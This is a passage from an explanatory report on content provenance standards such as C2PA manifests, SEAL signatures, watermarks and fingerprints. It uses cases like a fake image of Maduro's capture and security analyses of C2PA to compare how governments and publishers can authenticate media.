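# Content provenance standards as an instrument of policy: how governments compare ways of authenticating media, and how early adopters shape the standard

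## What are provenance standards, and why do governments use them?

Provenance standards are shared technical rules for recording where an image, recording or text came from and what happened to it afterwards, so that others can check the record. Companies and broadcasters began work on the main ones around 2019, partly to protect genuine news from forgery. AI image and video generators have since become cheap and convincing, and governments have become interested in using the same rules to tell the public which media are AI-generated. EU law has required providers of new AI systems to mark their output since 2 August 2026, and providers of older systems to do so since 2 December.

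The best-known open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. It works by attaching a signed record, called a manifest, to a file. These records are publicly known as Content Credentials. Other methods hide a signal in the content itself (a watermark) or store a compact description of it elsewhere for later matching (a fingerprint).

### One picture, from generator to viewer

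On 3 January 2026 US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, and at first the public had no photograph of the event. A man in Spain who goes by Ian Weber told AFP that he made one by typing a short request into Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, then cropped off the visible Gemini mark and posted the result on X (Malay Mail, 2026). He posted it less than 20 minutes after President Trump announced the raid, from an account with about 78 followers. *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Portugal's Chega party and a Polish member of the European Parliament shared the picture, several online news outlets presented it as real, and a single post in Spanish drew 2.6 million views. PolitiFact found that Facebook users shared one activist's post of it 14,000 times.

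Several parties could have recorded the picture's origin, preserved that record or shown it to others. Google's software had embedded an invisible watermark called SynthID in the pixels, in addition to the visible logo. Weber then cropped the picture with an editing program. Programs that support C2PA can add such a change to a file's signed history. X could have tested the upload for Google's watermark and shown the result beside the post. Instead, users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether the picture was genuine, and in some cases it answered that it was. The party accounts and news sites could also have checked the picture before publishing it. AFP and other agencies did check, and Google's Gemini assistant found the SynthID watermark.

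So the picture's origin was recorded when Google's software made it, but very few of the people who saw the picture found out. Weber posted an admission under the original two days later, but it attracted almost no engagement. Annie Lab (2026) reported that in March several Taiwanese news outlets ran a different AI image of Maduro, in a prison cell, that fact-checkers had exposed in January.

This case illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The picture's *provenance* is the record of where it came from and what Weber did to it. Google's hidden watermark is an example of *marking*, which means adding a machine-readable sign of origin. A line under the post reading "made with AI" would have been *labelling*, which tells people about the origin directly. Gemini acted as a *detector*, a tool that looks for a mark and reports the result. Google is a *producer*, a term for those who make media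 or the tools for making it, including camera firms and newsrooms. X and the news sites are *presenters* because they show media to an audience.

*Interoperability* is the ability of one party's tools to read another's marks. There was little of it in January, when people could check for SynthID only through Google's own products. By October, Google had opened a free public detector that also recognises marked media from OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026).

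Fake images can fool professional newsrooms too. In early 2026 the Iranian agency SalamPix supplied AI-generated pictures to Abaca Press in France, which distributed them to larger agencies. From there they reached Der Spiegel, the Dutch service RTL Nieuws and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026, *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*). The Dutch agency ANP removed roughly 1,000 Iran-related photos from its database. German law generally lets a news outlet rely on what an established agency sends it. Outlets could hardly do otherwise, since Deutsche Welle alone receives about 140,000 agency images a day, too many for staff to inspect by eye. Provenance standards appeal to newsrooms and governments in large part because a machine can check a signature on each image.

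### What a mark can establish

Even if SalamPix had signed its fakes, the signature would have proved only that the agency issued those exact files, not that they showed what happened in Tehran. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of the main methods, that valid provenance data "is not proof that the content is true", and that how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. C2PA (2025) says the same of its own records. A checking tool can confirm that a record is well formed, has not been tampered with, belongs to the file and was signed by an issuer on a trusted list, but it cannot confirm that the scene in the picture took place. The record may also have gaps, because some programs alter a file without updating its history.

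A mark can therefore establish a file's origin and handling, but people easily misread even that. On 28 November 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photo of himself watching a football game with his father. OpenAI's checking tool found a SynthID watermark in it. Khanna said he had used AI to blur some family photos for privacy, and he posted a version without the AI edit, in which the tool found no mark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) concluded that the picture was not AI-generated. By Khanna's account, the watermark correctly showed that OpenAI's software had processed the file, and anyone who took it to mean that he and his father had never watched the game was wrong.

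AI detectors can also give unclear or inconsistent results. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. The denials could have been mistaken, since phones and apps can apply AI edits that their owners don't notice, but viewers can't tell from the phrase "made or edited" whether an image was fabricated or only touched up. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini several times about a doctored photo that the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that Google's AI had manipulated the image, but in its third answer it said that Google's AI had not made it.

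The absence of a mark is even weaker evidence, and in most settings it proves nothing. Marks do sometimes expose a fake. In July 2026, fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). But they could find it only because the forger had used a generator that adds one, and generators outside the scheme leave no such mark. Heavy filters, or photographing a picture off a screen, can also limit detection, as the European Broadcasting Union's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* warned. Nearly all genuine photographs from before these schemes existed are unmarked too.

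### The liar's dividend

Fakes also do harm by giving people an excuse to reject real media, a problem researchers call the liar's dividend. Someone embarrassed by genuine footage can dismiss it as AI-generated, and that excuse becomes more plausible as convincing fakes become more common.

During the war with Iran in early 2026, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that a real video of him, in which he seemed to have six fingers, showed an AI double. Forensic researchers explained the extra finger as a trick of the light. Netanyahu then posted a clip from a coffee shop, holding up both hands, and sceptics asked why his cup stayed full after a large sip. Chopra (2026) reported in *What's real anymore?* that one AI detection tool scored this genuine clip "96.9 percent AI-generated" while other tools reached the opposite conclusion. A signed record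 from the camera would have given doubters firmer evidence than a detection score, though they might not have checked it.

There is experimental evidence that the excuse works against written reports. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants received text or video reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politician. When the reports were written, false claims of misinformation raised support for the politician across partisan groups, and did so more than silence or an apology. The claims largely failed against video. That is reassuring only if people still trust video as much as they did when the experiments ran, before anyone could make convincing synthetic video in seconds. The Netanyahu episode suggests that they trust it less, though one episode among people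 already inclined to believe conspiracy theories is weak evidence.

The dividend does not require an outright lie. In October 2026, after riots in France, President Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated imagery of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that he did not identify the images. AI images of French protests did circulate that month, and elected officials and a police union shared some of them without checking (Loupia, 2026, *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées*). When an accusation is true of some pictures but does not identify them, it casts doubt on authentic pictures too.

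This is the strongest reason for marking real media as well as synthetic media, but doing so has a drawback. Once signed photographs become normal, an unsigned one looks suspicious, even though it may come from a witness with an old phone or a source with good reason to remove identifying data. A standard that makes it harder to dismiss real media as fake when people have the right equipment can therefore make it easier when they don't. Young and colleagues list the discrediting of legitimate media without provenance among the problems that still need research.

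### Why a market may supply too few marks

Some companies add marks voluntarily. Google put SynthID in Weber's picture seven months before the EU duty began. But companies have little incentive to add marks, even though they are useful, and a little algebra shows why.

Suppose signing its pictures costs a newsroom *c* a year and brings it *b*, in extra revenue or fewer disputes, while readers, rival newsrooms and fact-checkers together gain *v*. The newsroom signs only if *b* > *c*, so when *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *v*, it leaves its pictures unsigned even though the total benefit of signing would exceed the cost. Economists would call *v* a positive externality, a benefit to people who did not pay for it. Both *b* and *v* also depend on how many phones, browsers and platforms can read the signature. If none can, both are close to zero and nobody signs, which leaves platforms little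 reason to add software to read signatures.

According to Cultural Policy Hub's *Content Provenance, the Media, and Democracy*, participants in a Canadian workshop in April 2026 said that news outlets hesitate to invest in provenance systems because they see no immediate financial benefit and do not yet trust them. Large networks may be able to afford the investment when local papers cannot. Platforms routinely strip provenance data from files, and the technology for restoring it shifts the cost from platforms to newsrooms that are already short of money. Participants also thought that major platforms might slow progress because they earn from engagement and speed. These are the impressions of people who mostly want the standard to succeed, so they do not show how large the problem is, but they are consistent with the incentives.

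### How the main standard began

Companies built a standard even though no law required them to. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, launched the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to develop ways for creators to attach attribution to their work. In a separate effort, Project Origin, Microsoft worked with the BBC and other news organisations to let audiences check whether a report came from its apparent publisher. Young and colleagues credit a Microsoft research team under Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientist, with a prototype for certifying news reports, videos and transcripts.

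In February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a photo-verification company, founded C2PA to write one technical specification for both purposes. Some papers date C2PA to 2019, but that is when the Initiative began. Both still exist. C2PA writes the specification, and the Initiative promotes it and supports open-source tools.

The founders' early work centred on helping honest publishers and creators prove that their material was theirs, and disclosure of AI-generated content was added later as an expanded use. This matters for policy because governments mostly want the disclosure, and they want it from people who may not wish to give it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* counts more than 6,000 members, but this is a loose measure because joining does not require a member to mark any pictures. It also points to Google's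 Pixel 10 phone and a Sony video camera, which produce Content Credentials. It says that regulation did not create the mission but "undeniably accelerated awareness and adoption in 2025".

### What a government can do with a standard

A government that wants more marks, or more readable ones, has roughly six options, which it can combine. They run from gentle to forceful.

- It can study the methods and publish what it finds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology did so in 2024 with an overview of technical approaches, and Young and colleagues build on its definitions. This binds nobody, but it gives officials and companies a common vocabulary.
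- It can endorse a standard, for instance by recommending it or by backing a voluntary code. The Canadian workshop sketched a code with lighter expectations for a community journalist than for a national broadcaster.
- It can use the standard for its own media. Participants in the workshop wanted federal and provincial departments to sign their data releases and research reports, and to demand provenance support when they buy public-facing systems. Procurement matters because it gives vendors a paying customer before the public has shown any interest. The example only works if the government is a trustworthy signer, and the doctored White House photo is a reminder that this is not automatic.
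- It can fund adoption. Grants for newsroom equipment and software address the gap between *b* and *c* directly, and they matter most for local papers. The workshop also proposed making compliance a condition of journalism grants, which is a good deal less voluntary than it sounds.
- It can refer to a standard in law. A statute sets the duty, and a code or technical standard fills in how to meet it. The EU pairs Article 50 of its AI Act with a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, that signatories use to show compliance. Engineers can then update the method without a new act of parliament, but whoever writes the code or the standard gains a share of the lawmaker's power.
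- It can write its own standard. That gives a government the most control over what the record contains and who may sign. It also risks a national mark that foreign tools cannot read, on pictures that cross borders in seconds.

The control that attracts governments to provenance standards also creates risks. Participants in the Canadian workshop worried that a government in charge of a provenance system could use it to silence critics or track down a journalist's source. They wanted creators to be able to decide what identifying information goes into the record.

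## How do the competing methods work?

In public debate, people often call all of these methods "AI watermarking" (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, *AI Watermarking*, 2026). This causes problems in policy because the methods serve different purposes. A signed manifest can carry pages of detail but is lost when someone takes a screenshot, while a watermark may survive the screenshot but holds little more than a serial number.

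### Signing a photograph with C2PA

Suppose a press photographer photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA, and a picture editor crops the image before publication. Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), sets out what the camera, the editing program and the reader's checking tool must each do. Version 2.4 followed in April.

The camera first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. In a worked example from the 2025 edition of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, these include camera details, a thumbnail and the hashes that tie the record to the photograph (the "hard binding"). An ordinary manifest must contain at least two assertions: a list of actions (here just "created") and a hard binding. An AI image generator writes the same kind of record, with a field that identifies the source as a trained algorithm.

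C2PA separates "created" assertions, which count as the signer's own statements, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere in the workflow and which the signer does not vouch for. A caption that the photographer typed in would be a gathered assertion. A display that mixes the two would give readers the impression that the camera maker vouches for the caption.

The camera makes the hard binding by running the file's bytes through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same string. Because the manifest sits inside the picture file, a hash of the whole file would have to cover a manifest that contains the hash. The camera therefore reserves space for the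 manifest, leaves that space out of the calculation, and fills it in afterwards. C2PA also lets the camera leave out other parts of the file, such as location data, but the hash then does not detect later changes to them.

Next the camera builds the claim, a short document that lists the hash of each assertion, and signs it with a private key. It attaches an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use for secure connections, in which a certificate authority states who owns the matching public key. The signer is usually the company that makes the camera or program, not the photographer.

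This nesting makes tampering visible. Suppose a forger paints a boat into the flooded street. The file's hash no longer matches the one in the hard binding. If the forger writes the new hash into the hard binding, that assertion no longer matches its own hash in the claim. If the forger corrects the claim as well, the signature fails, and making a new one requires the camera's private key. But the forger can delete the manifest, which leaves an ordinary unsigned photograph and no warning.

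The camera should also get a time-stamp, because without one the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires. The camera sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the date and time. If the camera has no connection, C2PA allows someone to add the stamp later, provided the certificate has not expired. The stamp proves that the signature existed by a certain time, but not when the photo was taken.

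### Adding an edit and checking the result

The picture editor opens the photograph in a program that supports C2PA, crops it and exports the result. The program checks the camera's manifest, copies it into the new file and adds a second manifest. The second manifest lists the crop as an action and the original photograph as the "parent" ingredient. It also contains a new hash for the cropped file and the result of the check. The program then signs the new manifest with its own certificate. C2PA recommends adding a manifest only at significant events, such as creation or export, because signing takes time and the reader's tool has to check each extra manifest.

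Other kinds of ingredient include components, such as the pictures in a collage, and inputs, such as the user's prompt for an AI-generated image. An editor can remove some assertions from an earlier manifest, such as the location of a source's house, but the new claim has to list the removal so that readers can see it. The editor can't remove the list of actions or the hard binding.

C2PA calls the reader's checking tool a validator. In no fixed order, it has to:

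1. find the newest manifest and test the signature on its claim, using the public key in the certificate;
2. trace the certificate back to an issuer on the trust list;
3. check the time-stamp, and look at any information on whether the issuer has revoked the certificate;
4. recompute the hash of each assertion and compare it with the claim;
5. check the manifests of any ingredients;
6. recompute the hash of the file and compare it with the hard binding.

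The validator then gives the manifest one of three grades. A *well-formed* manifest follows the format's rules. A *valid* one also has a good signature, made while the certificate was in date and not revoked. A *trusted* one also has a certificate from an issuer on the trust list. The trust list matters because anyone can make a certificate on a laptop and use it to sign a valid manifest. Validators must include C2PA's own trust list but may add other issuers, so two tools can grade the same file differently.

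The final check in the list applies only to the newest manifest. The camera's hash describes the uncropped photograph, which the reader doesn't have. The reader can confirm that the camera signed its manifest, but has to trust the editing program's claim that the manifest belonged to the picture it opened. A compromised program could attach the camera's manifest to a different picture. If the camera included a thumbnail, a careful reader can compare it with the edited picture.

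Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the specification fails to meet even its two stated security goals, detecting tampering with the record and detecting tampering with the protected part of the file.

C2PA began with pictures and recordings but has since extended manifests to live video and plain text. In a text file, the manifest is a series of invisible Unicode characters, so a retyped copy does not include it.

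### SEAL and unsigned metadata

Krawetz, one of those critics, works at Hacker Factor, the company that publishes code for SEAL (Secure Evidence Attribution Label), a rival signing scheme. SEAL relies on the domain name system, the internet directory that turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, instead of certificate authorities.

A newspaper that wants to use SEAL generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one in its domain's DNS entry. When it signs a picture, it adds a small record that names the domain and contains a signature covering the file and its existing metadata. The reader's software uses the domain name to look up the public key, then checks the signature.

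*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, lists several advantages. Readers can check a file without a central authority or company server, and the signatures are compact, whereas C2PA metadata often exceeds 10 kilobytes and can be larger than the picture itself. Some image hosts strip large blocks of metadata to save space.

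A SEAL signature shows that whoever controlled a domain signed the file. This is useful when readers already know the domain, such as a national broadcaster's, but much less so when they have never seen it. SEAL was designed to work without a central authority that approves signers, but this is also its main weakness, because a forger can register a domain one letter away from a newspaper's. If the newspaper lets its own domain lapse, the key is no longer available, and old signatures cannot be checked in the normal way.

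Unsigned metadata is simpler still. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains the photo metadata standards that news agencies use, defines a field called Digital Source Type. A generator can set this field to "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" to indicate that the picture came from an AI model. C2PA manifests use the same vocabulary but in a signed record.

Even a lone developer can add the IPTC field at almost no cost, and most software that handles photo metadata can read it. But anyone can delete the field, or change it to label the picture as a camera photo, without leaving a trace. Fritz concludes that such labels suit cooperative settings. One example is a stock library sorting its own uploads, since the contributors have agreed to the rules and the library controls the files after upload.

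### Hiding a watermark in pictures and sound

Metadata, signed or unsigned, is stored alongside the pixels, so a screenshot loses it. A watermark is a signal embedded in the pixels themselves. A watermarking system has three parts: an embedder that adds the signal, a secret key that determines the signal's form and location, and a detector that uses the same or a related key to find it.

Many recent systems add the mark to a finished picture, using two neural networks trained together. The first encodes a string of bits as small changes to the pixels. During training, a simulation then damages the picture as ordinary use would, for instance by compressing or cropping it, and the second network tries to read the bits from the damaged copy. Training penalises both visible changes and misread bits, so the networks learn to use faint patterns that survive the simulated damage. Damage left out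 of the simulation may still destroy the mark. One example is a regeneration attack, in which someone adds noise to the picture and has another AI model redraw it.

Google's SynthID adds a watermark to finished images. One neural network embeds the mark and another detects it, and Google trained the two together. For audio, SynthID converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment, adds the mark there and converts the result back into sound. For video, it marks each frame.

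Other systems add the mark while the model is making the picture. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. The Tree-Ring method puts a pattern of concentric rings into the frequencies of that starting noise. To detect the mark, software runs the process backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise, then checks it for the rings. With Stable Signature, developers instead retrain the last stage of the model so that every picture it produces contains a fixed string of bits. This is useful for models that people download, because users can easily delete a separate watermarking step from the code. A determined user could still retrain the model to remove the mark.

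Marking images during generation has drawbacks. Fritz reports that Tree-Ring lowers image quality and makes a model's pictures less varied. This method also cannot mark existing images, so it cannot help a newsroom with an archive of real photographs.

Watermarks carry very little information. Some can only be detected as present or absent. Others contain a number, commonly 32 bits long in small marks. A number of that length can distinguish about 4.3 billion pictures, but it is too short to hold a description of a picture.

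The detector also needs a rule for how many bits must match, because the software reads a string of bits even from an unmarked picture. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) limit the probability of a chance match to one in a million for each key, treating every bit from an unmarked picture as a fair coin toss. For a 32-bit mark, at least 30 bits must then match. The probability of 30 or more matching by chance is about 1 in 8 million, whereas for 29 or more it is slightly above one in a million. Real detectors may not behave like fair coins, so developers also have to measure the false positive rate on unmarked pictures.

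A tolerant watermark detector still finds the mark after heavy compression, but also after someone has edited the picture to change its meaning, so readers may take the altered version for the original output. Fritz suggests using a strict version of a watermark for secure verification and a more tolerant one for general detection.

Someone can splice one cloned sentence into an hour of genuine speech, so AudioSeal, an audio watermarking system, uses a detector trained to identify which parts of a recording carry the watermark. In video, compression can weaken a faint watermark because it saves space partly by predicting each frame from its neighbours and storing the differences coarsely.

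### Watermarking text

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one. Because text has no pixels to adjust, a text watermark has to be hidden in those draws.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed the best-known simple scheme in 2023. Before choosing each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list", then slightly raises the probabilities of the green tokens. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The lists change with every token, so a reader sees normal prose. Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count how many tokens are green.

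Let γ be the share of the vocabulary on the green list, *T* the number of tokens in the text and *g* the number that turn out to be green. In text written without the key, each token has a chance γ of being green, so the expected count is γ*T* and the standard deviation is √(γ(1−γ)*T*). The test measures how many standard deviations the count lies above expectation:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of 200 tokens (about 150 English words) should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 120, then z = 20/7.07, or about 2.83. Unmarked text would score that high about 0.2% of the time.

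Whether a 0.2% false positive rate is low enough depends on how many texts someone checks. A flag is fairly strong evidence about a single document, but a university that checked 50,000 essays that students wrote themselves would wrongly flag more than 100 of them. It could raise the threshold to a z of 4, which about one in 30,000 unmarked texts reaches, but a 200-token text would then need 129 green tokens to be flagged.

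Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. If 60% of the tokens are green, z is 0.2√*T*, which reaches 4 at 400 tokens. At 50 tokens z is only 1.4, which about 8% of unmarked texts would match or exceed. The scheme is therefore much better suited to essays than to social media posts.

The calculation also treats the tokens as independent, though they are not quite. A text that repeats a phrase repeats its green tokens too, so a careful detector counts each repeated pair of tokens only once. Predictable text is harder to mark. When only one continuation makes sense, as in a famous quotation or a line of code, the software can either leave the text unmarked or push for a green token and spoil it. Editing weakens the signal, and a thorough paraphrase removes most of it, because replacing a word changes both that token and the list of green tokens for the next one.

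SynthID's text method, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, picks each token by a tournament. It uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a series of random scores, each 0 or 1. The software then draws candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first score advances, with ties broken at random. The winners are paired again and compared on their second scores, and so on until one token is left. To check a text for the watermark, the detector recomputes its tokens' scores and tests whether their average is higher than expected for unmarked text.

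The main difference is how the schemes affect the quality of the text. The green-list scheme pushes the model towards green words, so a strong watermark can make the text worse. SynthID's two-candidate version selects each token, averaged over the random scores, exactly as often as the model would have without a watermark. Predictable text is still hard to watermark this way, because when all the candidates are the same word, that word wins the tournament whatever the scores are.

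### Recognising content that has no mark

Fingerprinting does not change the content. The owner of a picture stores its fingerprint in a registry, and software later compares other pictures with the registry's entries.

One simple method, pHash, reduces the picture to its coarse patterns of light and dark, then writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others. Shrinking or compressing the picture changes few of these bits, so software can recognise a copy by counting how many differ. A cryptographic hash, by contrast, changes completely when one pixel does. Newer fingerprints come from neural networks and can match copies that have been altered more heavily. Those from general-purpose networks capture what a picture shows, so they may match two different photographs of the same object.

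False matches become more common as the registry grows. If each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match and the registry holds *N* items, a search produces *Np* false matches on average. With one million items and a probability of one in ten million, that is roughly one false match in every ten searches. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore want a false-match rate of one in ten million or lower for services that hold millions of items. They also warn that researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from some kinds of fingerprint, so publishing a fingerprint may reveal more than its owner expects.

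Logging uses a similar idea inside an AI company. The provider keeps a copy or fingerprint of everything its system produces and searches this log when someone submits a suspect image or passage. It can search text by meaning as well as by exact wording, which may catch a paraphrase that would have erased a watermark. A log covers only that provider's output, and outsiders have to trust the provider to report the result accurately. Logging also requires keeping records of what users asked an AI to make, which many users would object to.

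Forensic detectors work without anyone preparing the media in advance. Some are classifiers trained on large collections of real and synthetic media to tell the two apart. Others look for specific clues, such as shadows that point in inconsistent directions or the absence of the noise pattern that a camera sensor leaves. Forensic detectors are the only option for a fake whose maker added no mark and kept no log.

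A forensic detector produces an estimate, with no record to check it against. The tool that misjudged Netanyahu's coffee-shop video was a forensic detector. Fritz notes that the statistical traces these detectors look for become harder to find as generators improve, so developers must keep retraining them on the output of new models.

### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA can combine three of these methods by using a watermark or fingerprint to recover a signed manifest after a platform has removed it. In the flooded street example, the newspaper's software embeds a watermark containing an identification number before publication. It records the number and the watermarking algorithm in the manifest, signs the manifest and stores a copy in an online repository. If the newspaper also registers a fingerprint, the software should compute it after adding the watermark, because the watermark can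 change the fingerprint. A social platform then shrinks the picture and discards the attached manifest.

When a reader's tool finds no manifest in the platform's copy, it looks for a watermark, reads the number in it and retrieves the matching record from the repository. If it finds no watermark, it can compute a fingerprint and search for a close match. C2PA recommends that a person review anything found by fingerprint, because a close match may be the wrong picture. The tool can send the whole picture to the lookup service, or it can extract the number itself and send only that, which reveals less about what the reader is looking at.

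Recovering the manifest restores only part of the original assurance. Its signature is still valid, but the hard binding fails because the platform's smaller copy has different bytes, and C2PA does not allow a soft binding to replace it. The reader learns that the newspaper signed a record for a picture very like this one. Someone may have altered a detail since then. Comparing the copy with the signed thumbnail would reveal an added boat but probably not a changed street sign.

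The tool must also look for the right watermark. C2PA's list of soft-binding algorithms had 53 entries on 16 September 2026, of which Kazempourradi and colleagues count 44 as watermarks and 9 as fingerprints. A tool with decoders for only a few of the watermarks will miss the rest. Finding the right repository can also be difficult. The algorithm list may give an address for the lookup service, but in late 2025 C2PA's members were still discussing how a tool could find one without a central directory.

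The table sets the methods side by side.

| Method | What it records | Who can read it | What commonly destroys it | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | Origin, edits and signer | Anyone with a validator | Metadata stripping, screenshots | The signers and the issuers on the trust list |
| SEAL signature | Which domain signed the file | Anyone with SEAL software and internet access | Re-saving, metadata stripping, screenshots | The owner of the domain |
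| Unsigned IPTC field | A declaration of AI origin | Anyone with a metadata reader | Metadata stripping, a false entry | Everyone who has handled the file |
| Image, audio or video watermark | The presence of a mark, sometimes a short number | Anyone with access to the detector | Heavy editing, regeneration by another AI model | Whoever holds the key and runs the detector |
| Text watermark | A statistical sign that a particular system wrote the text | Whoever holds the key, or users of their detector | Paraphrase, translation, short excerpts | Whoever holds the key |
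| Fingerprint | A resemblance to a registered item | Anyone with access to the registry | Heavy cropping or editing | Whoever runs the registry |
| Provider's log | That one company's system produced the item | The provider | Deletion of the log, heavy rewriting | The provider |
| Forensic detector | Nothing in advance; it estimates origin from traces | Anyone with the tool | Compression, new generators | Whoever built and tested the tool |

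## How well do the marks hold up under test?

Researchers tested most of these methods in 2026. The basic cryptography of signed manifests held up, and the best watermarks survived ordinary compression and cropping. Many failures came from how people had built or used the surrounding tools, such as verification programs that accepted a signature made with a compromised key. Text watermarks did worse, because changing a modest share of the words was enough to hide them.

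### C2PA against its own goals

In April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues published the first formal analysis of C2PA, and they revised the paper in June. In a formal analysis, researchers model a protocol mathematically and use software to search for ways an attacker could leave the parties with conflicting beliefs. The team also tested real products. Its work covered version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme through which C2PA certifies products. One author works at the US National Security Agency, and another is Krawetz, whose company publishes the code for the rival SEAL scheme.

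To C2PA's two stated goals, detecting tampering with the manifest and with the protected part of the file, Golaszewski and colleagues added three that they consider essential for any such system:

- the camera and the validator should agree on the time-stamp;
- two conforming validators with the same trust list should agree on whether a manifest is valid;
- a validator should detect a change anywhere in the file, including the parts that C2PA lets a signer leave out.

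They concluded that C2PA met none of the five.

The most serious problem concerns compromised keys. When someone steals or misuses a signing key, the issuer can revoke its certificate, but C2PA does not require validators to check for revocation. It made the check optional to protect privacy, since the permitted method involves querying an online service about a particular certificate. Adam Horshack showed how to get a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. A second conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

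This one gap undermines all five goals, because anyone with a compromised key can sign anything. A forger without a key can't exploit it, and the team does not criticize the underlying cryptography.

An attacker can also remove a time-stamp and attach another, because the stamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the stamp. An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so the easiest trick would be to make an old picture look recent. This deception is common in breaking news, where photographs of one disaster are often passed off as photographs of the next.

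The team also changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone leaves location data out of the hard binding, so the signature stayed valid, and the validator Proofmode Verify displayed the false location. C2PA allows such exclusions so that people can remove a sensitive location later. That aim is reasonable, but showing an unprotected location beside a valid signature can lead readers to trust both.

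Signed records can also expire. An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

C2PA's certification might not catch these problems. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the programme relied largely on what companies said about their own products, without examining how the products worked or reading their source code.

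The proposed repairs would require validators to check for revocation, which they could do more privately by downloading a list of revoked certificates. Signers would put time-stamped evidence inside the signed record. The hard binding would cover the whole file, with an additional signature whenever someone removes private details. Independent auditors would test certified products.

The team reports that C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of its suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of its remaining concerns. Young and colleagues add that, since version 2.3, the conformance programme has set security levels for signing certificates. A validator could use these to tell a signature made in secure hardware from one made by an ordinary program.

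The "none of five" verdict is somewhat harsh, because the critics set three of the goals themselves. But with the Nikon image, C2PA failed by its own standard, using a real camera and real checking tools. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems right, at least for legal evidence, until validators are required to check for revocation.

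### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A validator can work correctly and still mislead, because a signed statement can be false. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) built files in which the manifest and the watermark each passed its own check, even though the manifest described ordinary photo editing and the watermark in the pixels identified the picture as AI-generated.

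The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and embedded a 256-bit watermark using Meta's Pixel Seal. They then signed copies with one of two manifests, without breaking any encryption or forging anyone else's signature. One manifest labeled the picture as created by an AI model. The other recorded an edit in a photo program and omitted the AI-origin field, which C2PA does not require every signer to fill in.

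To imitate normal handling, they also made three altered versions of every watermarked image before signing: one compressed, one cropped and enlarged, and one put through a simulated screenshot. These 1,500 files brought the total to 3,500 test images. A joint check, which read and compared both marks, classified every image correctly.

The perfect score came under favourable conditions. The detector knew which 256 bits to look for and required three quarters of them to match. If the bits read from an unmarked picture are random, the chance of 192 or more matching is far below one in a trillion. Nobody in the test tried to remove the watermark, and removing it would have left the false manifest uncontradicted.

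The researchers also signed the files with a certificate they had made themselves. C2PA classes such a manifest as valid but not trusted, so a strict validator would have warned the reader. To get the "trusted" grade, a deceiver would need to process the picture with a program whose certificate comes from a listed issuer. That may not be hard, because such a program signs a record of what it did to the file and may have no information about where the file came from.

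Checking the manifest and the watermark together is still easy and worthwhile, but it can't show why they conflict. A camera manifest alongside an AI watermark might mean fraud, or it might mean that someone used AI to blur a few family photos, as Congressman Khanna said he had.

### Watermarks and fingerprints in ordinary use

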